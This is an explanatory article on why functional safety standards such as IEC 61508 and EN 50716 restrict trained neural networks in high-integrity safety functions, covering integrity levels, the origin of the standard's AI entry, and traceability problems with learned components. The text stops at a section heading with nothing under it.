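# Learned components in high-integrity safety functions: why standards restrict them and whether that should change

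## Safety functions, integrity levels and learned components

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when a hazard arises. Examples include a sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats and a circuit that stops a press when someone reaches inside. The field's main international standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 1998 and revised in 2010. It grades techniques for writing safety software, and it lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at all but the lowest of four levels of required reliability. Engineers disagree about whether that advice should change, because trained neural networks now do jobs, such as finding people in camera images, that hand-written programs do poorly.

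### What a safety function does

A safety function is an action that a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state when a particular hazard arises. IEC's introductory report *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) gives the example of a thermal sensor in an electric motor's windings that switches the motor off before it overheats. Insulation that withstands high temperatures protects against the same hazard, but it isn't an example of functional safety because it doesn't have to act. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives two typical examples of safety functions, emergency stops and protective stops on robots and machine tools.

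Ordinary control, by contrast, keeps the equipment doing its work. A fault in it is often obvious at once because the product comes out wrong or the line stops. But many safety functions go months or years without being needed, and a failure can go unnoticed all that time. Designers therefore often build the safety function as a separate system with its own sensors and switches. In railway signalling and on many machines, however, safety depends on control functions that run all the time, so the safety standards cover those functions too.

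The safe state also varies. For a press, it is standstill. The definitions in the current edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), allow for situations in which a safe state lasts only while something controls the equipment. An aircraft in flight is an example. A designer who cannot make the equipment safe by stopping it has fewer ways to limit the damage from a faulty component, learned or not.

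### Why one standard has so many descendants

Before the 1980s, engineers built safety logic from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists their reasons: software was less transparent than wiring, its faults could stay hidden for years, it was too easy to change, and there was no agreed method for developing it safely. IEC 61508 later provided that method. Neural networks now draw almost identical complaints about hidden faults and poor transparency.

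The IEC wrote the standard for every industry, with the development of sector standards as a major aim. Committees in particular industries then adapted its concepts to their own equipment. IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries, IEC 62061 covers machinery, EN 50128 covers railway software and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles. Manufacturers tend to certify a sensor or controller to IEC 61508 itself so they can sell it in several sectors, while a refinery owner who assembles certified parts works from IEC 61511. Advice in IEC 61508 can therefore affect equipment whose builders never read it. The 2010 edition is still the published one, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected date for its successor.

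### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades each safety function by how reliable it must be. The grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), run from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). A SIL applies to the whole function, from the sensor that detects the hazard to the switch or valve that acts on it.

The measure depends on how often the function has to act. If it has to act less than once a year on average, which the standard calls low-demand mode, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when needed. If it has to act once a year or more, or works continuously, the measure is the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

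| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The weak end of SIL 2 corresponds to one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years, of running. The IEC considers the strong end of SIL 4 the limit of what a relatively complex system can achieve at present. Some industries leave SIL 4 out as unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, though many railway signalling functions meet it. The argument over AI is about high-integrity claims, which are claims that a safety function meets SIL 2 or above, or a comparable grade in another sector.

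The required level follows from the risk. If demands arrive at a certain rate and the function fails on some fraction of them, the accident rate is the one multiplied by the other:

accident rate = demand rate × PFD

Consider a machine with a danger zone around its moving parts. A camera covers the zone, a neural network trained on pictures of people examines each image, and a relay cuts the power when the network detects someone. Suppose that a person enters the zone once in ten years, that every failure to stop the machine injures that person, and that the tolerable rate of such harm is 2 in 10,000 years. Then

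permitted PFD = (2 ÷ 10,000 per year) ÷ (1 ÷ 10 per year) = 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002

The function may fail on at most two demands in a thousand, which falls in SIL 2. This means it has to make accidents 500 times rarer than they would be without it.

The result depends heavily on the demand rate. If people walked into the zone every day, the function would be in high-demand mode, and an injury would follow almost as soon as the function failed. The rate of dangerous failures would have to stay below 0.0002 a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is SIL 3. Machinery builders normally work with hourly rates anyway. IEC 62061 sets its targets per hour and stops at SIL 3, according to Pilz's *IEC 62061* page. The once-in-ten-years case follows IEC 61508 itself, and its figure of 0.002 is easier to reason about.

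### Random and systematic failure

The relay in this example can fail because its contacts weld together, which is a random hardware failure, meaning one caused by physical wear or chance. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from records of thousands of similar relays and use it to calculate a probability. For a single part with λ undetected dangerous failures per hour, tested every τ hours by maintenance staff, the average PFD is roughly λτ/2. A relay with 2 × 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour and a yearly test has an average PFD of about 0.0009. This is nearly half of the 0.002, and the rest must cover the camera, the network and the wiring.

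A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or training. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a workplace-safety reference from the International Labour Organization, lists typical triggers such as unforeseen combinations of inputs, environmental conditions, wrong sensor readings and poor operator interfaces. According to an ISO report quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, systematic failures occur "with a probability equal to 1" when the conditions for them hold. This limits the value of duplication, because two copies of one program will go wrong together on the same input, whereas two relays seldom weld shut in the same week.

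Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. According to the IEC's answer on the subject, reprinted in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, engineers can generally show by numbers that they have met a SIL target only for random hardware failures. For software, they have to judge the quality of the methods. "SIL 2 software" is therefore shorthand for software developed with techniques that are adequate under the standard for a SIL 2 function, and does not imply that anyone measured a failure rate.

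The 2010 edition states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets a developer treat the function's failure target as achieved after meeting all of the standard's requirements. The step from good practice to a figure such as 0.002 is a convention, which the IEC bases on industrial experience and judgement. The convention may well be sound, but it means that conventional software in a SIL 2 function is usually accepted because the industry trusts its development process, and not because it has demonstrated the failure rate that critics would like a neural network to demonstrate.

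A systematic fault always causes a failure when its trigger occurs, but triggers occur more or less by chance, depending on the mix of situations in which the function has to act (its demand profile). The fraction of demands on which a program fails is therefore a meaningful measure, even though nothing in the program is random. There is a separate dispute about how many tests it would take to show that this fraction is small.

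### Recommendation grades

Since the argument for software runs through its development, much of IEC 61508 consists of tables of techniques with a grade for each SIL. The software tables use four grades:

- Highly recommended (HR): a developer who leaves the technique out must explain why.
- Recommended (R): the developer may choose something of similar capability instead, without giving reasons.
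- A dash: the standard makes no recommendation for or against.
- Not recommended (NR): the standard advises strongly against the technique, and a developer who uses it anyway must justify the choice in detail.

The hardware tables add a fifth grade, mandatory.

The grades become stricter as the SIL rises, though not for every technique. Lundteigen's adaptation of the table on programming languages lists strongly typed languages, in which the compiler can catch many mismatches before the program runs, as HR at all four levels. Systematic checking of the error-prone parts of a language has a dash at SIL 1 and 2 and becomes HR at SIL 3 and 4. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) note in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* that artificial intelligence is NR from SIL 2 upwards.

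An NR grade allows a technique, but the developer must justify using it, usually to the satisfaction of an independent assessor. A firm that wants a certificate on a predictable date has good reason to avoid making that argument, so the grade can still keep the technique out of products.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A (lowest) to D (highest). Civil aviation uses design assurance levels (DALs) from E, for failures with no effect on safety, up to A, for failures that could bring down the aircraft. The aviation standards developed in parallel with the IEC 61508 family rather than from it.

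As a rough guide, engineers match ASIL A to SIL 1, ASIL B and C to SIL 2, and ASIL D to SIL 3, with no automotive counterpart to SIL 4. They match DAL D, C, B and A to SIL 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. These pairs are unsuitable for conversion, so a component certified on one scale has to be assessed from the beginning on another. A SIL starts from a required reduction in risk. An ASIL is based on how severe the injury would be, how often drivers are exposed to the hazardous situation, and how well they could control it, while a DAL is based on the worst consequence of the failure. The numerical targets also differ. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures an hour, which falls under SIL 4 in the IEC 61508 table.

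### What a learned component is

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves.

*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes how developers produce such a component. For the person detector, the process would be roughly as follows. The developers collect images of the danger zone and similar places, mark every person in them, and divide the images into training, validation and test sets. The network is a long calculation that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an image into a list of possible people with a score for each. A training algorithm compares this output with the marks on the training images and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The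 developers use the validation images to choose settings, such as the score above which the machine stops. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more people but also stops the machine for objects such as coat racks. The developers then use the test images, which played no part in training or in choosing settings, to estimate how often the finished detector misses someone.

The requirement "stop the machine when a person comes near" enters the trained network only through the choice of images and their labels, not as an explicit rule. If no image shows a person crouching or wearing a rain cape, the detector may miss such people, and it will tend to miss them each time they appear in the same way. Under IEC 61508, this is a systematic failure originating in the training data. Adding a second copy of the network would not help, because it would have the same fault.

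A frozen model is one whose parameters stay fixed once training ends. Like a released program, the version in service is the one the developers tested. Its surroundings can still change, for instance when the factory installs new lighting or the workers change uniform, and the images then become less like those in the training set. Myklebust and colleagues propose monitoring the component, retraining it offline when its performance drops, verifying the new version and then replacing the old one. Each replacement counts as a modification, which under IEC 61508 can send the project back to an earlier stage of development. It can also reduce the value of the previous version's operating record. Lundteigen warns that an upgrade can make field data invalid even for ordinary equipment.

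The detector in the example is frozen, but a model that keeps learning in use adjusts its own parameters while it guards the machine. It might adapt to the new uniforms without anyone's help, but after months of images of an empty floor, it might also become worse at detecting the rare person who walks in, and no engineer would have approved the change. Test results and operating hours describe the component as it was when they were collected, and a component that keeps learning has changed since then.

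## What the standards say about artificial intelligence, and where the wording came from

The advice against artificial intelligence in IEC 61508 comes from one row of Table A.2 in Part 3, the software part of the standard. The table lists techniques for designing the architecture of safety software. The row is labelled "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and has a dash at SIL 1 and NR at SIL 2, 3 and 4. People who cite it often leave out "fault correction", and much of the disagreement about the row's scope is about those two words.

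The table contains grades but no reasons. Readers have to look for an explanation in Part 7, a catalogue that briefly describes each technique.

### The clause behind the entry

IEC describes the technique in clause C.3.12 of the 2000 edition of Part 7. The technique is meant to react to possible hazards "in a very flexible way" by combining several methods and process models with a safety analysis that runs during operation. An AI-based system might forecast faults by calculating trends, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision. It would do this in "diverse channels", which are parallel paths that engineers build differently so that one mistake does not disable them all.

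If one of three sensors measuring the pressure in a tank started to drift, a program of this kind would detect the trend, use a model of the process to identify the faulty sensor, and replace its reading with an estimate so that the plant could keep running. A simpler safety function might treat the disagreement between the sensors as a fault and shut the plant down.

According to the clause, AI can support these tasks very efficiently because its rules might come directly from the specification, and engineers could check them against it. The approach might also prevent the common mistake of writing a specification with a particular design already in mind.

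Rules that engineers can check against a specification are typical of an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules written by people. The clause's two references are consistent with this. One is a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming by Bidoit and colleagues, and the other is Luger and Stubblefield's 1989 textbook *Artificial Intelligence and the Design of Expert Systems*. The same annex describes the "safety bag", an independent monitor, and cites another 1980s conference paper for it, *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*.

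This was a normal view of AI at the time. Ladkin (2024) recounts in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic, made considerable progress through the 1980s in areas such as automated reasoning, task planning and expert systems. Interest in neural networks was growing, but the large trained networks that most people now mean by "AI" came later.

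### Discarding faulty data instead of correcting it

After the favourable description, a note in C.3.12 refers the reader to the "negative recommendations" in Table A.2 and to a warning in clause C.3.2. That clause covers error-detecting and error-correcting codes, which add bits to a message so that the receiver can detect or correct errors. The warning is that a safety-related system will normally have to discard faulty data rather than try to correct it, because only a predetermined fraction of errors can be corrected properly.

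A simple code that transmits every bit three times shows why. A 1 is sent as 111. If interference flips one bit, the receiver gets 101, and a majority vote restores the 1. If it flips two, the receiver gets 001, and the same vote produces a 0, which is wrong but looks like any other valid result. A receiver that only detects errors would reject both 101 and 001, because neither is 111 or 000, and would miss an error only if all three bits flipped.

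If each bit flips independently with probability p = 0.01, the chances of accepting a wrong value are

with correction: 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

with detection only: p³ = 0.000001

Correction lets through about 300 times as many wrong values as detection alone, but with detection alone the receiver throws away about 3% of messages. Detection alone is usually a good choice for a machine that is safe at standstill, since a rejected message causes at most an unnecessary stop. It is less attractive for an aircraft in flight.

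A program that repairs a sensor reading by inference has the same weakness as the majority vote. Most of its repairs may be right, but the rest of the system cannot detect which ones are wrong. In addition, the designer of an error-correcting code can calculate which errors it will correct, but nobody can do this for a program that reasons about faults in general.

The cross-reference to C.3.2 is the only reason Part 7 gives for the negative grade. It is a reasonable objection to automatic repair, but it has little to do with how a program acquires its behaviour and does not mention training data, neural networks or perception.

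The grade must also date from the first edition of Part 3, which IEC published in December 1998, because the clause of 2000 already refers to it. The 2010 revision kept the description as clause C.3.9. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post from about 2018, quotes the description's remark about efficient support from the 2010 text and sees some hope in it that the restriction might loosen.

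### Criticism of the tables

Some specialists criticized the tables as a whole before there was much argument about the AI row. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, complains that some labels are very general and others very specific. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, whereas "reliability block diagrams" is a single method for calculating a system's reliability from that of its parts. Ladkin proposes a commentary on every label, from a few paragraphs to a short essay.

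The AI row, which Ladkin does not discuss, has the same defect. Its first two words name a whole field of research, but its last two name one narrow use. A commentary of the kind Ladkin wanted would have had to specify whether the row covers the whole field or only that use.

The other complaint is that there is little evidence the tables work. Ladkin reports some consensus among experts on critical software that following them has no demonstrable correlation with the quality of the resulting program. Some companies have decades of data showing that their code is good, but they also have a particular culture and stable staff, so the data cannot isolate the effect of a method. The grades given to techniques lack evidence too. An NR records a committee's judgement, which may be a good one, but no published failure rates for AI-based fault correction support this entry.

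Ladkin also observes that industry asked for guidance on the standard and that the national committees offered none between revisions. Users got guidance from commercial training courses instead. This may help explain how one row came to have two quite different meanings.

### The narrow and broad readings

On the narrow reading, the row covers AI that corrects faults while a system runs, as its label describes. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) describe the row as concerning "AI functions for error correction" in *AI at work*, a German review of standards for workplace AI. They add that IEC 61508 does not yet address the specifics of AI systems, let alone learning ones.

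On the broad reading, the row covers every use of AI in a safety function. Sovrano and Masetti read it this way, as does the Analog Devices post, which summarises the row as advice against AI at any level above SIL 1. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, another chapter of the Norwegian course text, goes further by telling students that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. This is too strong for an NR grade, and SIL 1 has no negative grade. Lundteigen supports the statement with four properties that the standard expects of software, including predictable behaviour, but presents the explanation of why AI has trouble with them as a personal reflection.

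Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, base the broad reading on a neighbouring row, dynamic reconfiguration. They argue that repeated learning is a form of dynamic reconfiguration, so the standards rule it out. But Part 7 describes dynamic reconfiguration as moving software onto the hardware that still works after a failure, which a frozen model does not do. The argument is stronger against a model that keeps learning while it guards a machine, although even that differs from what the clause describes.

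The grades of related techniques offer a further clue. The European railway software standard EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), has an architecture table with many of the same techniques. (CENELEC is the European committee for electrotechnical standards.) It grades several ways of dealing with errors as follows:

| Technique | What it does | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
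|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detecting codes | Reveal damaged data | R | HR |
| Error-correcting codes | Repair damaged data | – | – |
| Re-try | Runs the same code again | R | R |
| Recovery block | Runs an alternative program section if a result fails a test | R | R |
| Backward recovery | Returns to an earlier saved state | NR | NR |
| Forward recovery | Alters the current state so that it becomes consistent later | NR | NR |
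| Dynamic reconfiguration | Moves software onto the parts that still work | NR | NR |

Detection techniques have better ratings in the table than correction techniques, and three techniques that involve no AI but keep a faulty system running by changing its state or layout are rated NR. One exception is the recovery block, which is recommended even though it also undoes the effects of a failed attempt. The table also comes from a different committee. Even so, it suggests that the words "fault correction" alone could have led to an NR rating.

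Supporters of the broad reading can reasonably reply that the committee advised against AI in the 2000 clause even though engineers could compare the rules of the AI it describes with a specification. A trained network has no such rules, so the objection to it should be stronger. Ladkin provides the premise for this argument, writing in 2024 that standard methods can verify most software built on symbolic AI but not software built on machine learning. The argument works if the committee objected to AI as such, but if it objected to automatic repair, the objection does not extend to a network that only finds people in camera images.

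The wording, the position among fault-handling techniques, the references and the pointer to C.3.2 all favour the narrow reading. The broad reading is better understood as a sensible extension of the standard's general approach to a technology the standard does not describe.

The person detector from the earlier example needs SIL 2, and under either reading its developer has to make a case to an assessor. Under the broad reading, the table's grade counts against the technique, so the developer must justify using it in detail. Under the narrow one, the row does not apply, but the developer still has to satisfy the rest of Part 3 with a technique that the table does not list. The assessors' guide to Part 3, The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, treats the tables as guidance and allows alternative techniques that meet the spirit of the standard,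 provided the assessor confirms that they suit the required level.

A small design change could remove the difference. If the developers added a second network to reconstruct parts of the image hidden by dirt on the lens, that network would correct faulty data during operation, so the row would cover it on both readings.

### The railway standard adopts the broad reading

The current railway software standard, EN 50716, replaced EN 50128 and was approved by CENELEC in October 2023. Its table lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" without mentioning fault correction, so the entry cannot be read as covering only that use, and is wider than the one in IEC 61508. The table grades it NR at all four SILs, with a dash only for Basic Integrity, a grade below SIL 1. The NR grades therefore start one level lower than in IEC 61508.

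The list of technique descriptions in EN 50716 begins with an empty entry, D.1, marked as intentionally blank. D.1 probably contained a description of AI fault correction in an older text. The AI row now points to a new annex instead.

Unlike IEC 61508, the new annex gives a rationale written with machine learning in mind. CENELEC explains that railway software gets much of its integrity from engineers breaking system requirements into smaller ones and checking each step, and that training a network does not allow this. The annex then lists four unsolved problems: obtaining complete and accurate training data, verifying the trained software, validating a function that the network only approximates, and dealing with small input changes that can completely alter the result.

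Under the annex, if an application has to meet a SIL, the program that defines the network and the algorithm that trains it must still follow the normal requirements, since both are conventional software. The platform that runs the trained network will probably have to follow them too. CENELEC expects machine learning to require methods in addition to the existing ones.

The reasons also depend on the state of the art in 2023. CENELEC says that nobody could yet be confident of solving the four problems with existing techniques or those under development. It adds that research is under way and that generally recognised good practice "has yet to emerge". Such objections can become outdated, whereas the warning in IEC 61508 about correcting faulty data would apply however good verification became.

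As in IEC 61508, a developer may still use a technique graded NR, but must record the rationale in the software quality assurance plan or a document it refers to. EN 50716 also lists approved combinations of techniques, which the assessor must accept if the developer has applied them correctly. The assessor may accept any other combination the developer justifies, but does not have to. A project that uses machine learning therefore loses the guarantee that its techniques will be accepted, and on a signalling contract this could be enough to rule machine learning out.

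Some people in the industry nevertheless read the entry as a prohibition. *AI in Railway Software*, a white paper from the software supplier Critical Software, says the table prohibits AI as an element of the software architecture at any SIL but leaves room for generative AI as a development tool. EPSF, the French rail safety body, took a more open view in *Artificial intelligence* (2023), dated one week before CENELEC approved EN 50716. The note collects first thoughts on the conditions under which trained models could be authorised in safety-critical railway applications. Its working group admits it has no expertise in machine learning and offers the note as a basis for discussion.

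CENELEC is preparing an amendment to clear up what the proposal calls "misunderstandings" about the entry. According to BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, the British notice of the proposal, the new text will state that the table mainly concerns the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. It will also give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. The grades will stay as they are because the proposers consider standards for verifying AI in such fields too immature to justify looser grades. CENELEC's draft, *Railway Applications* (2026), went out for comment in April 2026, and its catalogue entry gives a publication date of April 2027.

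### No entry for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, takes neither approach. The Analog Devices engineer found no mention of AI in it and concluded that, in theory, car makers should fall back on the advice in IEC 61508. The engineer also remarked that AI already seemed to be widespread in new automotive technology, which suggests that few car makers agreed. They had some reason to disagree, since ISO 26262 has its own tables of techniques, and a company that follows it does not need to consult Table A.2.

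DO-178C, the main software standard for civil aircraft, has no entry on AI either. In both sectors, the obstacle is ordinary requirements that a trained network cannot meet in the usual way, such as tracing each part of the software back to a written requirement. If the IEC deleted the AI row, learned components would be in the same position under IEC 61508. Developers would no longer have to argue against an NR grade, but they would still have to show how millions of trained parameters implement a written requirement.

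## The case for the restriction: learned behaviour cannot be fully specified or inspected

People who want to keep the restriction object mainly that it is hard to show how a trained network carries out a written requirement. They can accept that a network finds people in camera images better than any hand-written program. But developers cannot normally measure the failure rate of safety software, so assessors rely on a chain of documents and checks from the hazard to the code, and training leaves gaps in that chain.

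### The V-model

Engineers usually draw the chain as a V. The left arm runs down from the hazard through the safety requirement and the design to the code. The right arm runs back up through tests, each checking the product against the step at the same height on the left.

A thermal sensor that protects a motor is a simple example. The hazard is overheating, and the safety requirement might be to cut the power within one second of the windings reaching 130 °C. One routine reads the sensor, and another compares the reading with the limit in a few lines of code. A programmer first tests the comparison at 129, 130 and 131 °C, then tests the two routines together, and finally heats a real motor.

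Reviewers also check that each step on the left adds detail to the one above it without changing the meaning. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) summarise the reasoning behind ISO 26262 as the principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software to an acceptable level. The evidence of rigour is that an assessor can trace any line of code to a hazard, or any hazard to the lines that deal with it.

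### The missing links in the person detector

The person detector from the earlier example has to stop a machine when someone enters the danger zone. Its chain looks like this:

| Step | Conventional software | Person detector | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Moving parts injure someone | The same | Present |
| Safety requirement | Stop within a stated time | The same, but nobody has defined "person" | Mostly present |
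| Software requirement | A rule that gives the right output for every input | A collection of labelled images | Missing |
| Design | Parts with separate, stated jobs | Layers whose roles emerge during training | Missing |
| Code | Lines that trace to a requirement | A traceable program that runs millions of untraceable parameters | Missing for the parameters |
| Unit test | Checks each part against its own requirement | Checks that the arithmetic is right | Missing for the task |
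| Final validation | Staged hazards on the real machine | The same | Present, with little beneath it |

The chain first breaks at the software requirement. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, then at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch, described this break in 2012 in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. They explain that when a function has to classify objects, developers have only samples to work from, and every step below the software requirement becomes general-purpose. The same network design could learn to find people or parcels, and only training makes it specific to the job. Code coverage rules would still require a test of every untrained neuron, but such tests show only that "neurons behave like neurons".

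The labelled images are a poor substitute for the missing requirement. Fifty thousand of them determine the right output only for those images, whereas "Cut the power at 130 °C" determines it for every temperature, including those nobody tested. Training does not verify the network either, because, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, the network is at best correct by construction for the images it learned from. The dangerous cases also tend to be rare. If a person enters the zone once in ten years, the factory's recordings will contain almost no examples, so the developers have to stage them and may miss some cases.

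Some gaps are hidden in the higher steps. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report from the German ExamAI project, gives the example of detecting a worker with an infrared camera. The method assumes that the worker has a certain temperature and that the camera can detect it through whatever the worker is wearing. Conventional designs also depend on such assumptions, but engineers usually have to write them down to derive the next step. With a learned component, training can build an assumption from the images into the component without anyone noticing.

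### Randomness is the weaker version of the argument

Critics often describe the problem as randomness. According to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), which is mainly about large language models, the safety researcher Philip Koopman holds that the V-model needs rigour, while machine learning provides only probabilities. In *Artificial Intellegence and Functional Safety*, a talk for The 61508 Association, Wiggins and Hume (2024) list "variability" among the hazards of AI, by which they mean that the same input does not always produce the same output.

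This is true of a language model that picks its words by sampling, but not of a frozen person detector, which performs a fixed calculation and should give the same answer for the same image. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a better description from CoDANN II, a study of neural networks in aviation: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Even if the detector is perfectly repeatable, its behaviour may not match the requirement on images that nobody has tried.

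### Why reading the network does not help

Engineers could fill some of these gaps if they could read what a component has learned. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a reviewer could find bad logic in a pedestrian detector even without a specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like. A reviewer who saw that the detector relied on yellow helmets would know that it would miss a visitor without one. But a neural network's parameters are numbers that mean nothing individually to a human reader, so nobody can review the network in the ordinary way.

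Ladkin concludes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal structure and operation engineers cannot analyse. Statistical testing could in theory replace them, but Ladkin calls its use for safety software controversial. Researchers are developing ways to explain neural networks or prove properties of them, but these are not yet equivalent to a line-by-line review.

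*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the British consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, finds that current AI applications generally lack a specification of their expected behaviour and make decisions opaquely. It concludes that these two problems together make hazard analysis very difficult and limit what testing can achieve. If a component keeps learning in service, its developer would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Adelard would still allow AI on nuclear sites. It recommends analysing the whole system first and using AI where the system can tolerate its failures.

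Newer models raise a similar worry. In December 2025, agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal, quoted in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, reads the guidance as urging caution about relying primarily on language models for safety decisions, because they are unpredictable and hard to explain.

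### Retraining can change anything

When a programmer changes the temperature limit from 130 to 125 °C, a reviewer can work out which parts of the program the change affects and repeat only the relevant checks. Reviewers cannot narrow the checks this way after retraining, because the training algorithm may adjust every parameter. If the factory introduces grey uniforms and the developers add a thousand pictures of them to the training data, the new network could miss a crouching person whom the old one detected. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining.

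Training on the same images can produce different networks. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, explain that training algorithms search for a good set of parameters and can stop at any of several, which may differ greatly in structure even if they behave alike. Ladkin adds that researchers have found networks whose decisions depend on the order in which they received their training data.

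How much this matters depends on the kind of evidence. A developer can easily run a stored set of test images through a new version every night. But engineers' understanding of the old network's inner workings may be useless for the new one, and staged tests on the real machine cost almost as much the second time.

### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

The 2017 paper appears to be the first detailed check of ISO 26262 against machine learning. Salay and colleagues identified five areas that machine learning affects:

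- Hazards: drivers may trust an assistance system too much and stop watching the road, so people can come to harm although nothing has malfunctioned.
- Faults and failures: training adds new kinds of fault, such as bad data or an unsuitable network layout. The resulting failure is the familiar one of a wrong output for some input, so the existing failure analysis still works.
- Training sets: they replace the complete specification on which the V-model depends.
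- Extent of use: a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no separate parts for engineers to specify and check.
- Required techniques: many of them make sense only for written code.

For the last area, they went through the 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of which apply to individual units, the level at which they assumed developers would use machine learning. About 40% of the 34 (13 or 14) do not apply to a learned component at all. For example, the standard has a rule against using one variable name for several purposes, but a network has no variable names in that sense. The other 20 or so either apply directly or need adapting. Testing at boundary values applies directly because it does not depend on how the unit works inside. Fault injection also applies directly, and for a network it means breaking connections or changing parameters at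 random. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together, would need adapting.

The 40% figure somewhat overstates the loss. Salay and colleagues note that the techniques favour languages such as C, and that this bias also obstructs mature alternatives such as functional programming, which is not generally considered unfit for safety. They suggest that the standard should require techniques by purpose, for instance "accepted clarity increasing" techniques instead of a rule about variable names. They also find that many of the highly recommended techniques still apply directly, but mostly at the lower integrity levels, which helps the case for the restriction.

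Salay and Czarnecki later measured the effect of the two main obstacles separately. They gave each method a weight of 2 if ISO 26262 highly recommends it and 1 if it only recommends it, and calculated

share of methods left = total weight of usable methods ÷ total weight of all methods

They then averaged the result over the four integrity levels:

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
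|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but unreadable | 26% | 97% |

The person detector has both problems. Only methods that work despite both can be used on it, which leaves at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods. These shares count methods and do not measure how much safety each one provides, but they suggest that being unreadable hardly affects testing if there is a specification to test against. A network that imitated a known formula would therefore be much easier to assess than one that recognises people, although a developer who has the formula could usually program it directly.

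### The preference for simplicity

Safety engineers prefer simple designs, just as they want traceability, because a person has to be able to check the design. Salay and colleagues point to rules in ISO 26262 that limit component size and require each component to have a coherent job. Small parts are easier for an assessor to understand, and engineers can analyse them separately and then combine the results. The standard's coding guidelines also call for low complexity.

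Simple designs can still be wrong. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a 2009 German court case about an airbag that opened when the car hit a pothole. The designers had defined an accident as a certain acceleration in a certain direction, which the pothole also produced. The software apparently had no error, but the specification was too crude, and the V-model did not prevent that.

But engineers can study this kind of mistake in advance by listing the events that produce such an acceleration and estimating how often they occur. According to Spanfelner and colleagues, when a function is learned from samples, nobody can judge beforehand, even in theory, what the samples have left out. This seems to be the strongest argument for simplicity. Engineers can usually say under which conditions a simple device will fail, whereas there may be no shorter way to describe a network's failures than to list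 the images it gets wrong.

Salay and Czarnecki turn the preference into a rule. Developers may use machine learning for a safety requirement only after assessing that ordinary programming could not meet it acceptably. They contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", which nobody can specify completely, with "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which a programmer can implement with radar or laser sensors. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so for avoiding collisions the second requirement includes the first.

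A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows the attraction of this rule. As Ladkin recounts, an experimental Uber vehicle sensed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, but its classification of her kept changing during the five seconds before it hit her. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in braking system, and Uber's own system braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. Braking for an obstacle would not have required classifying her. However, a car that brakes hard for every object its sensors report would be unpleasant and sometimes dangerous to drive behind, which is one reason developers want classification.

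### The reply: a learned component or nothing

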